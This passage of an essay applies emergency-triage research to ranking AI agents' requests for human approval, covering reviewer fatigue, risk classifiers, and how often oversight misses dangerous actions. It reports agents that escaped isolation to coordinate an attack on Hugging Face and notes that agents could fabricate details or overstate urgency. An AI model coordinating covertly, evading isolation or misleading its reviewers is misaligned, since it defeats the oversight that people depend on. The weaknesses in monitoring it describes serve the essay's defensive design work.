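A newer model, GPT-5-mini, did not do better with children. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 228,104 children's visits and found 73% accuracy. The reason could be the model's smaller size, the mix of pairs, or the difficulty of judging sick children from notes. Results also vary widely between models on the same patients. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026), ChatGPT 4o matched the physician's triage level for 76.1% of children, compared with 53.1%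 for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3.

Comparing patients in pairs produces a queue only if the answers fit together. If a model puts patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, no order satisfies all three answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count how often this happens. For a long list, their measure of consistency is close to

ζ = 1 − 4r,

where r is the share of all groups of three that form such a circle. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce circles a quarter of the time and score 0. A judge with circles in 5% of groups would score 0.8.

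A program can get a perfect score of 1 and still produce a different queue each time, for example by reshuffling the patients at random before each run and answering every comparison according to that shuffle. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also ran each model repeatedly and measured how closely the resulting rankings agreed. When ranking both emergency patients and homeless people awaiting services, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen was the most stable between runs. Neither measure would detect a model that ranked some group of patients too low every time.

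### When the facts arrive one at a time

A triage nurse gathers information gradually, by questioning the patient and taking measurements such as a pulse. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on 425 real records spread almost evenly over the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index. They used software to turn each record into a conversation between nurse and patient. The models assigned a level both from the full record and from the conversation at five points as it unfolded.

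The researchers measured agreement with the recorded level by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the full record, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Every model scored lower when given the conversations. Removing the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the scores, while removing later turns made almost no difference. When asked, the models could list the warning signs mentioned later on, but in the four models for which the researchers could measure it, the probability given to the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

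In a further test on 50 of the conversations, models and three expert clinicians could decide when they had heard enough. Most models decided in the first half of the conversation. The clinicians waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295.

The gap is so large that some of it probably comes from the test. Real nurses choose the right level much less reliably than these clinicians did, so the simulated conversations must give clearer clues than real ones. The models also tended to answer level 2 or 3. This lowers their scores a lot in a sample with equal numbers of patients at every level, but it would matter less in a real department, where most patients are in those two levels. Neither point explains why more information failed to help. Taking the majority answer from several models would not solve the problem either, since the six models agreed with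 one another more than with the correct level, and a vote among them did no better.

### Advice straight to the public

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions that patients use without a nurse. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down. The chatbot had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

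The chatbot undertriaged 33 of the 64 responses about clear emergencies, or 52%, but these covered only four written cases. The cases were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 responses. Including those responses would lower undertriage to 17%. Like nurses, the chatbot recognised textbook emergencies but missed those in which the danger lay in how the patient's condition would develop. Its other errors were in the safe direction, as it ranked 65% of non-urgent responses too high.

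The friend's reassurance mattered only in borderline cases, where it raised the share of altered recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the estimates are consistent with an undertriage rate among Black patients from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than among White patients.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, then gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed only the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases the results were:

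| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original answer format, with a letter for the level | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage on the four-point scale fell in the 24–48 hour category. But most of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. A clinician who read a sample of the answers judged most of them safe and did not agree that the asthma patient needed an emergency department.

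This weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often chatbots fail, though the researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The conditional answers can still be harmful because they leave the last step of triage to the patient, who may not own a glucose meter or may decide to wait until morning. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, cites a study in which 53% of people whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, although some of them may not have needed to.

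Chatbots' stated confidence may not help identify their triage errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots had to state their confidence with each answer. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 that ranked an emergency too low.

### What past care teaches a model

Training a prediction model requires a label for every past visit, a recorded fact that stands for how urgent the patient was. Clinicians' decisions have already shaped whichever label the developers choose.

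The simplest approach is to train a model to predict the level the nurse assigned, but the model will then repeat nurses' errors. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covered 249,829 visits to seven American emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent levels than White patients, yet physicians evaluated them more intensively for the same main symptoms. A model trained on the nurses' levels will therefore rank these patients lower than one trained on how intensively physicians evaluated them. Tests of language models have the same problem. Williams and colleagues scored GPT-4 against nurses' levels, so it would have lost points wherever it avoided a nurse's mistake.

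Test results carry a similar bias. If a doctor does not order a blood test, the record holds no abnormal result, and a model trained on the record may treat the patient as healthy. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) looked for such gaps by matching Black and White patients on age, sex, complaint and triage level. Matching on triage level makes the comparison cautious, because if nurses rank Black patients too low, those patients are on average sicker than their White matches and would be undertested even if both groups were tested equally.

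Good triage changes outcomes such as intensive care, even though they look more objective. Suppose 100 patients arrive with the same signs, and 40 would become critically ill if they had to wait. Nurses recognise the signs and put all 100 in level 2, and prompt treatment keeps 30 of the 40 from becoming critically ill. The records then contain 10 critical illnesses in 100 visits. A model trained on them estimates the risk at 10%, and if the threshold for level 2 is 15%, it recommends level 3. A nurse who overrules it prevents the harm, but this also keeps the estimate too low the next time the model is trained.

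Death soon after a visit depends less on doctors' habits than hospital admission does. In *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (2019), Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues in Sweden trained models on ambulance patients to predict hospital admission, critical care and death within two days, and combined the three predictions into one risk score.

### In working services

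Triage software helps only if nurses make better decisions after seeing its recommendations. The overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of this, because a nurse who ignored the software would still agree with it about every easy patient. A better measure is how often nurses switch when they disagree with the software, and whether they switch to the right level. The review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* notes that the developers of one voice-operated system never formally assessed whether nurses accepted it.

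Levin and colleagues' data give indirect evidence that nurses do respond to the software. They compared the 180 days before and after it was introduced at each of three departments. The share of patients whom nurses put in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The departments also had 7,840 more visits in the second period, but even if all of those were minor, about 4,500 of the additional low ratings would remain unexplained. The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before, 22,721 after), so the software mainly divided up the large middle group.

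The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 minutes of that to the software. However, the two successive half-years they compared fall in different seasons, the rollout overlapped with the pandemic, and several of the researchers work for the company that sells the tool. The shorter stay is also not evidence that the right patients moved from level 3 to level 4. Hospitals still have a financial reason to buy the software. The researchers estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, and by $0.9 million if costs rise with each visit.

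It is unknown whether such software narrows the gaps between groups of patients. The equity figures in Ashour and colleagues' review are projections from assumptions, not observed results.

Randomised trials are rare and have concentrated on ambulance dispatch. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports one at two Swedish sites. It covered times when low-priority patients outnumbered the available ambulances. The trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw a risk score for these patients or worked as usual, and the main outcome concerned who got the first free ambulance. This is a good situation for testing software because the ordinary priorities no longer separate the patients and a wrong suggestion does limited harm. The trial cannot show whether the score would be safe for calls that might be emergencies.

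Software can also fail in live use in ways that tests on past data cannot show. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a Danish trial of cardiac arrest alerts in which the software processed only 74.7% of the calls because it was down for the rest.

Language models are further from use in triage. The studies by Williams, Narang, Srirag and their colleagues all compared a model's answers with triage levels already on record, and the nurses who treated those patients never saw the model's answers. Tests of the newest models still use written cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models.

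## A triage scale for AI agents' requests for help

Hospitals testing triage software can compare it with nurses, who have ranked patients for decades, but agents' requests for help have no such history. Most published figures on these requests come from programming agents, which work on a developer's files and ask that developer for permission.

### How agents ask in 2026

The simplest escalation is a permission prompt, in which the software displays the agent's proposed command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

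Since August, an automatic risk classifier has replaced most of these prompts for Anthropic's individual and team customers. Harmless actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier. A fast yes-or-no check screens the rest, and a slower check reconsiders only those the fast check would block. Ambulance dispatchers instead use their quick screen to find the few calls that cannot wait for the slower assessment. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This rule ignores the stakes, so three blocks in a row over a trivial matter will trigger it but one block over a serious matter will not.

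Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) or to ask for a missing password or access right (12%). Only 11% of the stops were to get approval before acting, so a scale designed only for dangerous commands would be of little use for ranking most of these questions. The percentages are approximate because Claude itself classified the sessions.

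The number of agents is already large. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes public measures of how well people oversee agents. Citing that paper, Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. Automatic screening blocked one in 47,000 of their more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month, about 700 a day. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person, so the automated review decides nearly all of them.

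Agents are also becoming able to do more without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. In both groups, more than half of the tasks still fail or need a person.

### What happens to the reviewer's attention

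An approval rate of 97% does not show whether people are careless, because most prompts are probably about safe commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

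The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. But they were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. Users do read some requests carefully. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because plans are summaries in ordinary language and come up much less often than commands.

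Code review shows a similar decline over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people reviewing agents' code. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code by Devin, another agent. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more than before. Better code from the agents could explain the rise, but the researchers found that changes in how much reviewers commented fitted habituation better than justified trust.

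Tired reviewers are one cause of damage by AI agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31 (including a few of the 80), the prompt did not tell users what they were approving. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script may contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

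*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats these findings as an allocation problem. A reviewer will read each request if an agent asks five times, but is likely to approve the dangerous one along with the rest if it asks 300 times. Each request therefore makes the answers to later ones worse, and a cautious policy that escalates more can catch fewer dangerous requests. The paper tests this by modelling a reviewer who tires, not by studying real ones, but Anthropic's testers behaved in much the same way.

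### Deciding whether to ask

If reviewers' attention is limited, agents should ask the questions whose answers matter most. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) works out which cases a prediction program should refer to a human expert, including when the expert can answer only a fixed number of them. Earlier methods handed the whole case to the expert, but in this paper the program combines the expert's answer with the information it already has.

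A question is worth asking only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose an agent must choose between a supplier who charges $10,000 and delivers in six weeks and one who charges $12,000 and delivers in three. The person who gave it the task did not say how soon the goods are needed. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that six weeks is too late, and late delivery would cost $20,000. Without asking, it should choose the faster supplier, at $12,000, because the slower one has an expected cost of $16,000. If it asks, it can take the cheaper supplier 70% of the time, which lowers the expected cost to $10,600, so the question is worth $1,400. If both suppliers delivered in three weeks, the question would be worth nothing, however uncertain the agent was about the deadline.

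*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases a test of agents on this principle. In each task, a person knows facts that are missing from the records, and software calculates exactly how much each fact could change the best decision. A good agent asks for the few facts that would change its plan. In real work nobody can calculate a fact's effect exactly, so an agent has to estimate it.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) is closer to a triage queue because several agents compete for one person's answers. It compares policies for when each agent should search for information, work or ask, and for which question the person should answer next. In its case study, agents choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date, and a scripted "human" always answers correctly. A real reviewer would sometimes be wrong, and more often later in the day.

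The budget can also change what an agent asks. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model learned when to consult a larger one. It did so more often on harder tasks, and when its budget allowed longer answers, it asked more often about the whole task. An agent that can consult people freely might similarly hand over its whole task, though the adviser in this study was another model.

### Published ways of ranking

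Researchers have proposed ranking schemes for related problems. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a method that aerospace and car makers use to rank possible failures. Software scores each agent failure for severity, probability and exposure, then multiplies the three scores. Failures in the two most severe categories also go to a person. This rule helps because multiplication can give very different failures the same rank. If each score runs from 1 to 5 and exposure is equal, a very unlikely disaster (5 × 1) ties with a constant nuisance (1 × 5).

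Computer security teams have the most experience with this kind of ranking, since their analysts receive far more alerts than they can investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines the aim as finding the most threats in the time analysts have, and cites researchers who consider severity alone an inadequate basis for ranking. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes a ranking in commercial use that orders only the incidents already in the queue, so it cannot find an attack that never raised an alert. A ranking of escalations would also miss agents that should have asked for help and did not.

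Anthropic has also graded harm after the event on a scale from 0 to 10. A 0 is a change the user can reverse on their own computer, a 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A second scale records how clearly the user had asked for the action. The two scales could serve as a reference standard for escalations, although a model did the grading.

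### An illustrative scale

The scale below is the author's own illustration. It combines parts of the clinical systems, and nobody has tested it. Software applies the steps in order.

A request is level 1 and goes to a person at once if harm is already happening or about to start, if the action would destroy something that nobody can restore, or if it would affect people outside the organisation who have not agreed to it. These conditions must be defined as narrowly as life-saving interventions are in the Emergency Severity Index. Deleting a file that has a backup is not irreversible, and a routine reply to a customer who wrote in does not count as affecting outsiders. If none of the conditions clearly applies but the software cannot rule them all out, the request is level 2.

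Level 2 also includes a list of high-risk actions, which often go wrong even when they look reasonable. Anthropic's rules for blocking actions are a good starting point for the list. They cover turning off logging, changing the agent's own permissions, using passwords that the agent happened to find, running code from unknown sources, and changing systems or jobs that belong to others. An organisation might add payments above a set amount.

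**Expected reviewer effort.** The software sorts the remaining requests by how many things the reviewer will have to check before answering, such as a document, a log or a colleague's opinion. Requests that need two or more checks are level 3, those that need one are level 4 and those that need none are level 5. Levels 4 and 5 can go to a separate fast stream, as minor cases do in many emergency departments.

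**Objective signals.** Finally, the software checks facts that do not depend on what the agent wrote: whether the command touches a live system, how many files or machines it affects, whether its destination is public, whether the agent has recently read text that looks like an attempt to hijack it, and whether the classifier has already blocked the agent several times. These signals can raise the level but never lower it.

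| Level | Maximum wait | Software reassesses every | If the wait runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | The agent stays stopped and the software calls a second reviewer |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | The agent stays stopped and the software calls the reviewer on duty |
| 3 | 4 hours | 30 minutes | The agent stays stopped and the request moves to the front of level 3 |
| 4 | 8 hours | 2 hours | The agent takes an option that it can undo, or skips the step |
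| 5 | 24 hours | 8 hours | The agent takes an option that it can undo, or skips the step |

The times are guesses, much as the Manchester limits were a compromise between local habits. Silence never counts as approval at levels 1 to 3. Software can reassess requests far more often than a nurse can, and each time it repeats the hard questions and rechecks the signals, because a request can become more urgent while it waits. For example, a level 4 question about a file format becomes more pressing if 40 other agents now need the file.

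Four requests show how the steps work. A request to delete a customer database with no backup is level 1. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. If it had asked first, the request would have been level 2, since the job might have belonged to a colleague. A request to choose between two page layouts, which the reviewer can settle by looking at one comparison, is level 4. A request to run "python3 setup.py" seems to need no checking, so it starts at level 5. If the software reads the script and finds that it downloads a program from an unknown site, the request moves to level 2.

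The agent's account of the request should carry little weight, because a mistaken agent will give a reassuring explanation. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. When Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on a set of dangerous actions from real sessions. But without them, if an agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

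Evidence from the same classifier supports letting the last check only raise the level. Anthropic's slower check, which can overrule the fast one and allow an action, cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A check that can only raise the level cannot lower it through that mistake, but it also cannot correct false alarms from the earlier steps.

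### Ten thousand escalations a day

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 escalations a day and 100 of them are high-stakes. With 30,000 agents, that is one request per agent every three days. Nobody has measured how accurately any scale ranks such requests, so the table borrows the sensitivity and specificity of three ambulance dispatch services described earlier and of Anthropic's classifier. It does not forecast how a scale for agents would perform. "Flagged" means ranked in the high-priority group, and the last column shows how many reviewers would be needed if each answered at most 50 flagged requests a day.

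| Source of the rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | High-stakes requests missed | Requests flagged | Flagged requests that are high-stakes | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perth, scripted questions | 93.3% | 48.7% | 7 | 5,170 | 1.8% | 104 |
| Western Cape, call-takers' judgement | 53.7% | 74.3% | 46 | 2,600 | 2.1% | 52 |
| Rovigo in Italy, nurses' experience | 78.0% | 83.8% | 22 | 1,680 | 4.6% | 34 |
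| Claude Code, fast check only | 93.4% | 91.5% | 7 | 930 | 10% | 19 |
| Claude Code, both checks | 83% | 99.6% | 17 | 120 | 68% | 3 |

With any of the dispatch rates, fewer than one in 20 flagged requests is high-stakes. Perth's rates miss the fewest high-stakes requests but flag more than half the queue.

The classifier looks far better partly because Anthropic measured its specificity on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, most of which were presumably not borderline. Escalations are harder to sort because an agent or a filter has already found them doubtful. If specificity fell from 99.6% to 95%, the two checks together would flag about 580 requests instead of 120, and 14% of the 580 would be high-stakes.

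The best rates also depend on how many requests the reviewers can answer. Suppose they can answer 2,000 a day and take flagged requests first, in random order. With no ranking they would reach 20 of the 100 high-stakes requests, compared with 36 using Perth's rates and 79 using Rovigo's. Perth's rates do worse than Rovigo's because they flag more requests than the reviewers can answer. They are better only when the reviewers can answer about 4,800 requests a day. Similarly, the right threshold for a trauma centre rises as places run out.

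Reviewers can see a dangerous request and still approve it. If they refused only 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 14 of the 100 with a perfect ranking and 13 with Perth's. At that refusal rate, improving the ranking would achieve almost nothing. Reviewers who see few requests, each with a clear statement of what could go wrong, should do much better than testers clicking through a coding session.

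### How the base rate changes the result

The assumption that 1% of requests are high-stakes is also a guess. The nearest measurement is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its agents' actions on its public service appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Many irreversible actions are harmless, which would make the base rate lower, while agents are more likely to ask about risky actions than routine ones, which would make it higher. Each cell in the table gives the number of high-stakes requests missed and the share of flagged requests that are high-stakes:

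| High-stakes requests per 10,000 | Perth | Western Cape | Rovigo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 missed, 0.2% | 5 missed, 0.2% | 2 missed, 0.5% |
| 100 | 7 missed, 1.8% | 46 missed, 2.1% | 22 missed, 4.6% |
| 500 | 34 missed, 8.7% | 232 missed, 9.9% | 110 missed, 20% |
| 2,000 | 134 missed, 31% | 926 missed, 34% | 440 missed, 55% |

When high-stakes requests are rare, nearly all flagged requests are false alarms, so the number flagged barely rises as high-stakes requests increase. With Perth's rates, reviewers would get about 5,130 flagged requests a day if ten of all the day's requests were high-stakes, and 5,340 if 500 were. Reviewers could therefore learn almost nothing about the level of danger from the number of flagged requests.

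Unlike an ambulance service, a company can change the base rate by changing when its agents ask for help. Suppose it prevented 9,000 of the 9,900 minor requests, for instance by letting agents make reversible changes without asking. The base rate would rise to 10%. With Rovigo's rates, reviewers would then have about 220 flagged requests a day instead of 1,680, and 35% of them would be high-stakes. The ranking would still miss 22 high-stakes requests. No plausible improvement in the ranking would save as much work. The gain depends on the filter removing only minor requests. A filter that also silently removed ten high-stakes ones would do more harm than a ranking with Perth's miss rate.

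A company using such a scale would have trouble counting its misses. At Rovigo's rates, the 8,320 low-priority requests include 22 high-stakes ones, so a random sample of 500 would turn up about one. At Perth's rates it would turn up fewer than one on average, so the company could not tell the two rates apart from a day's audit. It could measure its miss rate with far less work by planting requests whose stakes it knows, as Anthropic did in its experiment. But planted cases tend to be more obvious than real ones, so the result would probably be too favourable. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands but 83% of the dangerous actions that its employees' agents had attempted.

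## Where the comparison with patients fails

The calculation for 10,000 escalations a day treated each request like a patient, as a separate case that has one fixed amount of harm at stake and gets worse if it is handled late. Agents' requests often don't fit that description, and the differences affect both what a ranking should be based on and how much anyone can trust its error rates.

### A stopped agent usually does not get worse

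Hospitals need triage because illness continues while patients wait, though the harm from waiting varies. *Rapid transfer to specialist orthopaedic ward reduces mortality in hip fracture patients* found that, among 6,170 older people with broken hips, those who took more than four hours to reach a specialist ward had 44% higher mortality within 30 days, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and time to surgery. *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes* found no link between how long patients waited for a doctor's first assessment and whether they died in hospital, but such a link is hard to detect when doctors see the sickest patients first.

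An agent that has asked permission to delete a customer database can stop, and the database stays unchanged until someone replies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a suspicious session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

In patients, serious illness and harm from delay usually go together, so one scale can cover both. In agents' requests, the harm from a wrong answer is often large when the harm from delay is small, or the reverse. Suppose a wrong answer to the database request would cost $1 million, but each minute of waiting costs only $1 of the agent's time. A second agent has stopped halfway through moving an online shop's payment records. The shop loses $200 in sales every minute until a reviewer chooses between two ways of finishing, and a wrong choice would cost $5,000. The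 database request takes 20 minutes to check and the shop's takes five. Checking the database request first would cost the shop $4,000 in sales, while checking the shop's request first would cost only $5 of the first agent's time.

The illustrative scale is wrong to give the database request a five-minute limit, because that request needs a careful answer more than a fast one. A better system would order requests by the estimated harm that each minute of delay adds. It would also estimate the harm that a wrong answer could do, and use that to decide who answers and how thoroughly they check.

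The database request should still not wait until the end of the day, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Pauses can also cause harm. A deadline may pass, other agents may need the result, or someone may change the data the agent had read, making a correct answer to the original request wrong.

Undertriage is less harmful for a stopped agent than for a patient. If the database request is wrongly placed in level 3, the deletion is only delayed, provided the reviewer reads the request properly. Levels 4 and 5 of the illustrative scale are more dangerous because the agent goes ahead when the wait runs out, and software may have wrongly classified the action as reversible.

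### The size of one miss

Triage researchers count missed patients, which makes sense because a miss usually endangers one person. An agent's mistake may do no harm or affect millions of people, so counting misses is much less informative.

Suppose that, of 100 high-stakes requests, 90 could each cost $10,000, nine could each cost $100,000 and one could cost $10 million. A ranking that misses 20 of the cheapest has a sensitivity of 80% and leaves $200,000 at risk. A ranking that misses only the most expensive one has a sensitivity of 99% and leaves $10 million at risk, which is 85% of the total. Weighting each miss by its possible harm would correct the comparison, but it would not help a company measure how its ranking handles the worst cases. Even if the ranking caught 59 of them in a row, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 5%, and few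 companies will see 59 requests that could ruin them.

The threshold formula, 1/(1 + R), is also hard to apply here. If a needless review costs $20 and the possible loss is $10,000, R is 500, and a reviewer should see any request with more than a 0.2% chance of causing that loss. For a possible loss of $10 million, the threshold is about one in 500,000. No software can estimate such a small probability from a few cues. For the worst actions, the rule has to depend on what the action could do, however unlikely the harm seems.

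Companies can respond by capping the harm a single approval can do, through backups, spending limits and access to only one customer's records at a time. Doctors have nothing comparable. These caps make requests more like patients, and the ordinary miss rate becomes informative again.

### People who are not in the queue

When a nurse ranks a patient too low, the patient bears most of the harm. Often the patient can return to the desk, a relative can complain, or a caller can ring 999 again. When an agent asks to email 5,000 strangers or change a supplier's system, the people at risk usually don't know that the request exists.

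The company also has a reason to set its threshold too high, whereas NHS 111's is probably too low. The company pays for all of its reviewers' time but bears only a share v of the harm to outsiders, so its own threshold is 1/(1 + vR). With R = 19 and v = 1/5, that is about 21% instead of 5%, and the company will let through many actions that a reviewer should have seen.

Medicine has some of this problem too, since overtriage delays patients whom the triage nurse never meets, but most of those patients are in the same health system, which can count the delay. A ranking system can partly make up for the absence of outsiders by treating any effect on people who have not agreed to it as a sign of high stakes, regardless of what it costs the company. Liability for harm to outsiders would raise v and so lower the company's own threshold.

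### Evidence that the agent writes itself

A nurse can check a patient's story against their pulse, breathing rate and skin colour. When an agent explains why it needs help and how risky an action is, the explanation is only text the agent wrote. There is also evidence that agents judge their own work badly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. An agent could also learn to exaggerate the urgency of its requests if that got it faster answers.

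Uniform overconfidence would do little damage, because the estimates would still put the requests in the right order. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found stated confidence useful for ranking, but not as a probability until someone recalibrates it by checking how often agents that claimed, say, 77% actually succeeded.

The order is not always reliable either. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes a test in which a supervising agent reviewed other agents' data analyses and estimated how often a repeat would give a higher answer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the results of real repeats (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.34 when the data contained a real pattern and 0.18 when they contained none. The estimates were therefore less useful for analyses of pure noise, where a warning was most needed.

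When and how software asks an agent to estimate its chance of success may affect how reliable the estimate is. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, estimates made before the agent started tended to separate successes from failures better than a review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates. A ranking system could therefore record an agent's estimate at the start and ask a second agent to find faults in the request instead of rating it.

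The contrast with patients is limited. Ambulance call-takers must rely on words alone, and beta blockers can keep a very sick person's pulse normal. Agents also leave evidence independent of their explanations, such as the command itself and the files it would change. But OpenAI found that each step of a long task could look acceptable while the sequence produced a result nobody would have approved. Software that checks one command at a time can miss this, much as a single pulse reading can miss a steady rise.

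### Many copies, one mistake

Most patients fall ill independently of one another, so a department can roughly predict how many emergencies will arrive on a Monday, and a nurse's mistake about one patient is little evidence of a mistake about the next. Thousands of agents, by contrast, may be copies of the same model with the same instructions.

If 10,000 copies of an agent each have a 1% chance per day of misreading an instruction and proposing something harmful, and their mistakes are independent, reviewers will get about 100 harmful requests a day and hardly ever more than 130. If instead every copy misreads the same instruction, which comes up one day in 100, reviewers will get no harmful requests for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. The average is the same, but reviewers who can answer 2,000 requests a day could handle the first pattern and not the second. Errors in the software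 that ranks the requests can cluster in the same way. A sensitivity of 93% could mean that it misses seven high-stakes requests in every 100, or that it catches all of them for two weeks and then misses all of them for a day.

Using different models for the agents and the ranking reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve.

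Agents can also influence one another. During OpenAI's tests in July 2026, a large group of agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and most of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that once the attack was under way, nearly every agent that found the messages joined in quickly.

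Even then the agents did not all behave alike. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Medicine has shared errors too, since a badly worded question in a dispatch script affects every caller who hears it. Clusters even have an advantage, because software can group identical requests for a reviewer to answer once, and a company that finds one miss knows how to search for the rest.

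### The agent that never asks

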